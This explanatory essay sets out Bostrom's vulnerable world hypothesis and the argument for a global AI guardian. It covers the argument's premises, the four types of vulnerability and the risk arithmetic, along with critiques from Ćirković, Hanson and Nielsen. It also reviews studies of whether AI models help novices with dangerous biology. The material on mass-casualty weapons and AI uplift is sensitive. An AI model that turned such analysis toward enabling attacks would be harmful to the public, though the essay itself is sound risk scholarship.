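# The vulnerable world argument for a global AI guardian

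## What is the argument for a global guardian?

The vulnerable world argument starts from the possibility that some future invention will let a few people, or a few states under pressure, wreck civilization, and concludes that only an authority with power over the whole world could reliably stop them. Such an authority, human or artificial, is called a global guardian. Some writers add that an AI system would have to make most or all of the guardian's decisions, which would make it an AI guardian.

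The standard form of the argument comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, so an ideology or a way of organizing people could also be a black ball. He attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck, and once a ball is drawn it can't be put back. The nearest historical cases are European ships and weapons, which were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although those peoples had not invented them.

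Loosely put, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact statement is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi ...".

### The default condition and the threshold

Bostrom calls the present kind of world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. The first is limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The second is limited global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake.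 The third is diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's term also covers what happens inside states, and it allows for degrees. Even well-run countries fail to prevent every murder. Civilization survives this because one murderer can do only limited damage, but it might not survive if each murderer could destroy a city.

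Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is roughly 1.2 billion people. By his comparison, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of humanity. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent at most. Bostrom deliberately sets the bar below extinction because he thinks a disaster well short of it would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government. The lower bar makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also means that civilization might recover from some of these disasters. That complicates the comparison between disaster and remedy if the remedy is an authority that nobody can later remove.

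### The six premises

The hypothesis recommends nothing by itself. The full case for an AI guardian needs six premises:

1. Technological development will at some point make civilizational devastation likely by default.
2. Halting technology or changing human motives will not be enough to prevent it.
3. Only very reliable preventive policing and strong global governance give general protection.
4. Human institutions will not supply these in time.
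5. A sufficiently capable AI could.
6. The guardian's own harms and risks would be smaller than the ones it removes.

Bostrom calls the truth of the first premise, the vulnerable world hypothesis, "an open question", but adds that on present evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His examples of possible black balls range from weapons that anyone could build at home to experiments that go wrong by accident. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen comes closer to asserting the premise. He argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is that it will confer power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not any machine escapes human control.

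Bostrom does argue for the second premise, and his argument follows from the form of the hypothesis, on which devastation is likely if technological development continues and the default condition persists. The default condition has three features, so there are four ways to avoid devastation: restricting technology, changing the distribution of motives, improving policing, or improving global governance. He finds little general promise in the first two.

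Bostrom defines technology so broadly that halting it completely would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing particularly dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This gives people more time to prepare, but it is not a solution on its own if destruction has a permanent advantage over defence.

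Changing people's motives may reduce the risk only slightly, even if it halves the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to use a technology for mass destruction. Suppose a new technology makes it easy for an ordinary person to kill at least a million people. Nobody knows in advance whether the figure is one million or several billion, so nobody knows how many willing users it would take to devastate civilization. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability roughly evenly over orders of magnitude. Halving the residual then helps only if the required number lies between half the old residual and the whole of it, a range of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the plausible numbers span three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes between 10 and 5 per cent of the risk, which matches Bostrom's figures. The even spread is an assumption, but its details matter little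 as long as the uncertainty is wide.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks this leaves too few options. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he offers two additions to Bostrom's remedies. One is to map the space of possible technologies, so that people can find the black balls before drawing them. He points out that a driver with a broken car does not despair at its thousands of parts but takes it to a mechanic who knows how they fit together. He answers the worry that such a map is too complex to draw by citing famous claims of impossibility that turned out wrong, such as Orville Wright's that no flying machine would fly from New York to Paris. But these are failures of technological foresight, and the map would require such foresight. Even a good map would not stop anyone from drawing a ball marked black. Somebody would still have to keep every laboratory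 in every country from developing that technology, which leads back to global governance.

Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual's members. (Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution.) Bostrom's arithmetic limits how much shrinking the residual could achieve. But if Ćirković is right about the cause, an oppressive guardian would radicalize some of the people it was meant to stop, which is a problem for premise 6.

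Premise 3, on policing and governance, is the centre of Bostrom's paper. Policing has to be extremely reliable because threats of punishment do not deter everyone, and with some weapons one person would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Global governance is necessary because states may have strong incentives to strike first, to free-ride, or to refuse to police their own citizens. The word "general" in the premise is important because Bostrom doubts that any collection of partial measures would protect against every black ball. He recommends starting with such measures, including background checks for staff in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored providers of synthetic DNA, but each protects only against particular black balls.

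He only partly accepts premise 4, that human institutions will be too slow. He observes that decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament, even though both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger. He also thinks a new vulnerability could arrive with as little as hours or days of warning. He concludes that the protective capacities may have to exist beforehand. But he does not say that governments are unable to build them, and he sees state surveillance capacity growing quickly.

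Others are less hopeful about governments. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that the technologies now giving small groups new offensive power are also weakening states' ability to enforce the law. If so, asking states to watch their citizens more closely relies on an ability they are already losing. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives another reason to doubt that states can cope. It argues that once AI greatly speeds up technological change, the resulting challenges will arrive on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for".

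Torres also supplies premise 5, that the only plausible escape, "at least from our present vantage point", is what Torres calls a supersingleton, a world order run by a friendly superintelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed a more limited "AI Nanny" to keep the planet under control temporarily. Forethought more guardedly expects aligned superintelligence (superintelligence that acts as people intend) to solve some of the coming challenges but not all, partly because some will arrive first. The argument also fits awkwardly with Nielsen's view, because if superintelligence lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, building the guardian could create the vulnerability it is supposed to remove.

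Premise 5 is absent from Bostrom's 2019 paper, in which no AI governs. AI appears there partly as a surveillance tool. In his sketch of a fully monitored society, software classifies what everyone's wearable camera records and passes suspicious footage to human officers, who decide what to do. AI also appears as a danger, since a race could push a developer to launch a superintelligence before it is safe, and an AI police force could free a ruler from the fear of revolt. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), however, Bostrom had already listed a friendly superintelligent machine among the forms a unified world order could take, and had imagined it enforcing a few background conditions so discreetly that people would hardly notice it.

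Premise 6, that the guardian would do less harm than it prevents, has the least support in these works. Bostrom explicitly leaves it aside. Torres makes it a condition of the proposal by requiring the superintelligence to be friendly. Nobody has yet met that condition, so Torres urges more work on the "control problem" of how to meet it.

### Four kinds of guardian

People who agree that a guardian is needed may have very different kinds in mind. One candidate is a dominant state. Bostrom allows that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to gain the power to impose a rescue scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He adds that the means of stabilization need not be fully legitimate, though he is describing what the hypothesis requires, not endorsing such means. A second candidate is a federation or world state, in which nations give a common authority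 their major weapons or control over them.

The other two candidates involve AI. In one, a human institution would rely on AI systems to watch, sort and forecast, while people made the decisions. In the other, the AI would make the decisions, and only this is an AI guardian in the strict sense. An institution could easily move from the first to the second without noticing. If officials approve whatever the software flags because they have no time to do anything else, the software is in practice deciding.

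Each of the four could amount to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a later, shorter version of the argument by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe, also counts a highly robust system of cooperation between states as a singleton, alongside a world government and a hegemon, and takes no position on which would be best. Premise 3 is therefore compatible with a world that has no authority above the states. To rule that world out, a defender of the guardian needs premise 4, the claim that states will not build such cooperation in time.

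Premise 5 is about ability, so it does not by itself justify going from an institution that uses AI to an AI that rules. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that being better at detecting problems does not make a system the legitimate judge of what to do about them. The paper traces the opposite assumption, that greater ability confers the right to decide, from Plato's philosopher-king to central economic planning. It also raises the practical worry that people under an AI government could not audit its judgments, while its developers and operators would have the power to correct them. If so, an AI guardian might leave a small group of human rulers in place and make them harder to see.

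### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom himself concludes that his analysis gives "a pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, and to favour global governance capable of decisive action. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something but may be outweighed. For example, the time a new road would save is a pro tanto reason to build it, even if sparing a village in its path is a stronger reason not to.

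Readers have often missed the qualification. The news site Futurism, covering a talk Bostrom gave on the paper, reported him as arguing that mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity from its own technology. He does say that protection against a whole class of black balls would require such surveillance. But he leaves open whether the urn holds such a ball and whether the protection would be worth the drawbacks. He mentions the risks that despots would be safe from rebellion and that a captured world government would never allow alternatives. He says almost nothing about how to weigh such outcomes, and warns against taking his brevity to mean that the objections are weak.

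Bostrom thinks the argument should make people more favourable to surveillance and world government than they would otherwise be, and he says that even some net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for the sake of a general defence. He takes the strength of this reason for favouring them to be roughly proportional to the probability that the argument's first premise, the vulnerable world hypothesis, is true. Someone who puts that probability at 50 per cent therefore has a reason about ten times as strong as someone who puts it at 5 per cent but agrees with them on everything else.

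## How could an invention make civilization vulnerable?

How seriously to take the vulnerable world hypothesis depends partly on what a black ball could look like. Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", which changes one fact in the history of the atomic bomb.

### A bomb from glass, metal and a battery

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Physicists later learned that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if making a bomb had required only a battery and a metal object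 between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would presumably try secrecy first. The real Szilard asked colleagues not to publish some of their work on fission, with partial success. In the thought experiment, few colleagues would listen unless he explained why the subject was dangerous, and explaining would spread the secret. Secrecy would only delay the danger anyway, because advances in physics would eventually let any inventive student work out the trick.

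Suppose he then persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. The government can't give its reasons without revealing the secret, so the physicists it has put out of work speculate about them, and some guess correctly. An opponent of the ban may publish on principle, as the American magazine *The Progressive* did in 1979 when it printed secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Scientists abroad can make the same discovery. Once enough people know the secret, it will probably get out even if each of them is very discreet. If 1,000 people each independently have a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7 per cent.

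The remaining option is to control the ingredients. Civilization can't give up metal, but a government could ban glass and seize batteries. Pieces of glass would still lie around for years, and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects the political will for such measures only after explosions have destroyed a few cities. Even his optimistic version includes abandoned cities, paid informers and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can put together a bomb from the ruins, and the survivors face the same problem again once they relearn how to make glass and electricity.

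Bostrom stipulates that the trick is easy to rediscover, so secrecy and research bans fail, and that the ingredients are everywhere, so confiscation fails too. Real nuclear weapons need a scarce ingredient, which is a large part of why only nine states have them. The story shows that a technology could defeat the usual controls, but not how likely such a technology is. It also makes the difficulty of building a real bomb look like luck. Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy itself is cheap. If someone could efficiently turn electricity into a nuclear explosion, a kilotonne would cost around $50,000 at wholesale prices. Other things made the first bombs expensive, and nobody in 1933 could have known that they would.

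### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who does the damage and why. "Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons with a year's work, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. Forethought also warns that one release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth unless they had very substantial defences.

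In a Type-2a vulnerability, states that can devastate civilization have strong incentives to do so, even if there are only a few of them. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower could be reasonably confident of retaliating after a surprise attack, and submarines carrying nuclear missiles strengthened that confidence because the enemy could not expect to find them all. If submarines had been easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and warheads so fragile that one explosion destroyed others over a wide area, whoever struck first would have come through relatively unharmed. Suppose a state would lose a tenth as much by striking first as by suffering a first strike, and would lose nothing if neither side attacked. It does better to attack once it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 10 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side's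 fear increases the other's. The real situation may have been closer to this than planners believed. Bostrom cites a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the combined effect is devastating. In Bostrom's example, "worse global warming", the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He concedes that civilization could probably never have arisen on a planet with such a sensitive climate. Chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals that are also potent greenhouse gases, could more plausibly have created this kind of vulnerability if industry had needed far more of them and the warming had come late and suddenly.

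The people who cause a Type-2b disaster have ordinary motives, so finding and stopping fanatics would not help. A modest increase in altruism would help little. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent would be enough to tempt half the world. If people became more altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt half of them, this would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

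In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and by default the people who discover the technology accidentally cause devastation. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a particle physics experiment sets off a reaction that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed this possibility consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could be wrong.

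Bostrom's evidence that such mistakes happen is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction. But lithium-7 contributed even more, so the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, although the report on them called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one about igniting the atmosphere.

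The chance that a safety analysis is wrong can matter far more than the risk it calculates. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and where there is a flaw the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The real risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a lawyer's assessment of fears that a particle accelerator might create a dangerous black hole, gives some reason to take the possibility of error seriously. It considers the odds of disaster quite slim, but finds that physicists repeatedly offered airtight assurances and quietly dropped them when the science behind them no longer held up.

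In a true Type-0 case, even well-coordinated actors would choose to proceed and would be wrong. The Manhattan Project would not be a clear example even if the atmosphere really could burn. Had its leaders known of a 1 per cent risk that would take ten years to resolve, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb, and Bostrom would class that as Type-2a because rivalry drove the decision. Since coordination alone would not prevent a Type-0 disaster, a global guardian would have to be more cautious or better informed than the people it replaced.

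### How many people would it take?

Individuals matter most in Type-1. By a rough calculation, 1,230 of them could kill 15 per cent of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold, without coordinating or even knowing of each other. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, one in a million is 8,200, and 15 per cent of the population is 1.23 billion. If each successful attack killed a million people, the threshold would be reached if 15 per cent of the 8,200 each succeeded once.

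More generally, attacks reach the threshold when f × s × k is at least 0.15, where f is the share of people willing to attack, s is the chance that a willing person succeeds, and k is the number of deaths per success. Population size cancels out. Reaching the threshold takes 123 successes at ten million deaths each, 13 at a hundred million, or two at a billion.

The figure for f is the weakest of the three. Bostrom doesn't derive one in a million from data. He notes that the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and that hackers already disable city services for money, ideology or curiosity, but he adds that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. The figure is also a share of the whole population, including infants and people too ill to attack anyone. If the true share is one in a hundred million, the world contains 82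 such people, and at a million deaths each they would kill about 1 per cent of humanity, far below the threshold. At a hundred million deaths each, 13 of them would be enough to reach it. An error in estimating the residual therefore matters much more for moderately destructive technologies than for the worst ones.

The residual can also change in size. Ćirković warns against treating it as a fixed group of people, since experience and ideology can move people in and out of it. Bostrom expects the first attack to give more people the idea.

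A formula shows when his estimate holds that halving the residual would remove only 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. Let N be the number of people who would succeed, and R the number of successes needed for devastation. With Bostrom's even spread over orders of magnitude, if the possible values of R run from 10^a upwards over D powers of ten, and N lies within that range, the probability that N is large enough is

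P = (log₁₀ N − a) / D.

Halving N therefore lowers P by about 0.30/D.

Suppose each success could kill anywhere from a million people to enough to devastate civilization by itself. R then lies between 1 and 1,230, a span of about 3.1 powers of ten. If a tenth of the 8,200 succeed, N is 820 and the probability of devastation is 94 per cent. Halving N to 410 lowers it to 85 per cent. Halving the original risk, to 47 per cent, would require cutting N to about 29. If all 8,200 succeeded, halving the residual would not lower the risk, because 4,100 is still more than 1,230, the largest number needed.

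The calculation supports Bostrom when devastation is nearly certain, as it must be in a Type-1 vulnerability, because a drop of 10 percentage points is then a small part of the risk. With only ten expected successes, however, halving the residual would lower the probability of devastation from 32 to 23 per cent, removing almost a third of the risk. The even spread also reflects ignorance about a technology that nobody has invented yet. If people learned that a particular weapon would take between 500 and 800 successes, cutting N from 820 to 410 would remove the danger entirely.

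### Is invention like drawing balls from an urn?

If each draw from the urn has the same independent chance p of producing a black ball, disaster looks inevitable, because the chance of n safe draws is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But inventions aren't independent, and Bostrom says a more realistic urn would reflect this. He suggests giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that people get clues before they draw, and connecting some of them with elastic bands, because one discovery leads to others. The urn would be tubular, since some inventions have to come before others, and many people would be reaching into it rather than one careful person.

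Ćirković thinks the argument still treats invention as essentially random. He observes that all three features of the default condition become relevant only after a dangerous technology exists, and that none concerns how people choose what to develop. He considers technology more predictable than abstract science or art because engineers test and improve things in steps they can explain, usually starting from neighbouring technologies. The history of the chain reaction only partly fits this view. Rutherford knew the field as well as anyone and did not foresee it, but Ćirković notes that H. G. Wells wrote about nuclear war in a 1914 novel that inspired Szilard.

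People might have no clue that some black balls exist. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, someone could set the sand alight, and the burning magnesium would pull more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide and spread the fire across the planet. Only an advanced chemist would suspect the danger, and once one did, starting the fire would be trivial. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but his point that a long safe history proves little doesn't depend on this exact planet. Very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, but people who understand matter can search for the dangerous ones.

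He also argues that danger comes from a whole set of technologies, together with the surrounding institutions and natural conditions, rather than from one invention. Fire is much less threatening in a city with fire engines and building regulations. In the urn metaphor, a ball's colour depends on which balls people have already drawn. Bostrom allows for something similar when he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the danger starts with the discovery and could end if people found an affordable way to limit the damage, though he doubts that every destructive technology has such a remedy.

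### Could faster progress make the world safer?

If later inventions can close a vulnerability, there is a case for inventing more and faster. Research across many fields makes it more likely that people will have a defence by the time they need it, and faster research shortens the wait if they don't. Suppose a new weapon brings a 10 per cent chance of devastation every year until a defence is in place. Civilization would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving a ten-year wait and a 59 per cent chance of surviving a five-year one.

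*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025), puts this argument into a formal model. The model concerns existential catastrophe, a worse outcome than Bostrom's devastation, but the reasoning applies to both. In its simplest version, the risk at any moment, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of δ over all future time, and the probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). Moving faster through a range of technology levels means spending less time exposed to the risk at each level, which lowers X if X is finite and makes no difference if it is infinite. Stopping for good at a level that carries any constant risk makes eventual catastrophe certain. A later version of the paper concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may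 easily be high.

The result changes when the discovery process itself is dangerous, as with Type-0 vulnerabilities. If doubling the speed of research doubles the risk per year, society faces twice the risk for half as long, and the total risk stays the same. If it more than doubles the risk per year, because simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones, faster research can increase the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the overall effect in that case is ambiguous, since growth also makes societies richer and more willing to spend on safety.

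A defender of the vulnerable world argument can also reply that the model's optimistic results with policy assume a planner who regulates technology optimally, which the semi-anarchic default condition lacks. When safety policy changes over time independently of technology, faster progress can raise cumulative risk in the model, in one example from a finite amount to an infinite one. A defence must also be deployed after it is discovered. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while the defence has to reach everyone in time. Fast progress helps most if defences are cheap and spread quickly, but a technology with such a defence might never have been a black ball.

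### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the danger is growing. In a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage, but that nobody has shown him data with this trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an index of weapon lethality rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams, and Sandberg saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

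This is a good objection to anyone who says that the world is already becoming vulnerable in the "easy nukes" sense. It is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, which is only that dangerous capabilities will arrive at some point and doesn't require a gradual rise beforehand. Past experience with explosives was a poor guide to nuclear weapons. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military adviser during the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

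But this reply makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Nielsen accepts that it isn't empirically testable in the usual sense, because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop, but he thinks evidence can still make it more or less plausible. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the default condition persists. In his view, many technology enthusiasts assume that the world is friendly. Defenders of the vulnerable world argument have their own burden, because if they say that no trend is necessary, the absence of one can't count for much against them.

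Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases. He cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law" and suggests that very unlikely disasters may be an equally poor basis for policy. Some extreme scenarios favour more governance and others favour less, and he sees no easy way to weigh them against each other. Bostrom can answer that he claims only a pro tanto reason for stronger governance, one that other considerations could outweigh. But this doesn't address Hanson's complaint that if Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance, somebody should look equally hard for its unfamiliar dangers.

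## Is mass destruction becoming cheap?

Hanson asked for data, and some has become available since 2025, mostly about AI and biology. The experiments test only part of the first premise, whether AI raises a willing attacker's chance of success. They don't show how many people would attempt an attack, and they show little about how many would die.

### How many people would try?

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the best-known modern group that tried to bring about an apocalypse. As Nielsen recounts, it began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were educated and in their twenties and thirties, and some had scientific expertise. The leaders first predicted that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would destroy most of humanity and spare the cult's members. After they failed to win political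 power in 1990, they set out to cause the apocalypse themselves. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. By some estimates, the group had as much as a billion dollars in assets.

Aum Shinrikyo's attacks killed dozens of people. Its biological programme apparently killed nobody, and the anthrax that members sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. The chemical programme got further. Nielsen cites the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police found enough sarin to kill more than four million people, though the cult never came close to delivering that much. At 30 deaths per attack, reaching Bostrom's threshold would take about 41 million attacks.

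In 1995, the cult's money, scientists and apocalyptic motive were not enough to cause mass destruction. That is only mildly reassuring if the cult failed because of mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser would have caught. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would supply such advice and so "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

Aum Shinrikyo is a poor basis for estimating the apocalyptic residual, because most members knew nothing about the weapons. If all 10,000 members were willing attackers, this one group made up nearly two in every million people then alive, more than Bostrom's one in a million. If only a hundred were willing, the share was about one in 57 million.

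The estimate also depends on what people are willing to do. Most terrorists want something from the survivors, such as territory or a change of government, and a catastrophe that killed their own supporters would work against that. Governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and probably find it harder to raise money and recruit. Nielsen says that many people in history have wanted to destroy the world, but that they often suffer from serious mental illness and aren't especially competent. If so, multiplying the number of willing people by an average person's chance of success would overestimate the risk.

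No group attempting mass destruction has yet caused a global catastrophe. The task may be harder than it looks, or the people who attempt it may be bad at it. Existing policing may also work better than the vulnerable world argument assumes. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right, and only effective policing would count directly against the need for a guardian.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

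A large number of incompetent attackers might still be more dangerous than a few competent ones. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares them using a simple model. In the model, an attacker has to pass each of N steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing a step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to close to one for the strongest. Power is distributed according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

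In Sandberg and Nelson's model, an attack probably comes from a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps needed falls. In a simplified example, a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing any step, and ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance. If they all attempt an attack that takes six steps, about one weak actor and five strong ones can be expected to succeed. If it takes five steps, the expected numbers are about ten weak actors and six strong ones.

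| Steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 |

Removing one step makes the weak actors succeed ten times as often and the strong ones only about 1.1 times as often. A technology that handles some of the steps for its users could therefore change who is dangerous, even if it hardly helps a government laboratory.

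The hardest step in making a weapon does most to limit how many attempts succeed. If a weak actor has a one in 10,000 chance of getting some essential material, a million such actors can expect at most 100 successes, however easy the other steps become. Nuclear weapons seem to be an example. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, thought a crude bomb would be simple to make, and that his published remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get.

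In the model, strong actors are willing to attack, but a real state may not be if it fears retaliation or infecting its own population. The model still helps correct the assumption that the attacker would be a lone fanatic. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson complain that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". In a passage that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they argue that this leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". If a state is the most likely attacker, better policing of individuals won't help much, because the state would be policing its own scientists.

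### Does AI help with dangerous biology?

Two early tests found that access to AI models gave no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. In one, OpenAI gave some of 100 participants access to GPT-4. In the other, the research organization RAND ran a planning exercise with models from 2023. By early 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models.

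*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

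The AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

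Small gains at each step could compound over a long series of steps. If AI made each of six independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all six would be about 7.5 times as likely. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, since the same statistical model estimates a gain of only 1.32 times for the core sequence. But the trial left out some steps that might be the hardest in practice. The organizers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end.

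Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters expected completion rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. They greatly overestimated what beginners could do, which is a reason to be cautious about expert guesses of how many people could make a weapon.

One reason the AI didn't help more may be that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found when they went through the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the trial less reassuring, since better models remove that obstacle even if they can't teach anyone to handle cells.

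In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak doubt that the need for practical skill ever offered much protection, because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their view. More than half of the people without AI managed to keep cells alive and growing, which the organizers had expected beginners to find difficult. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, so inexperience still stopped most of them at some step.

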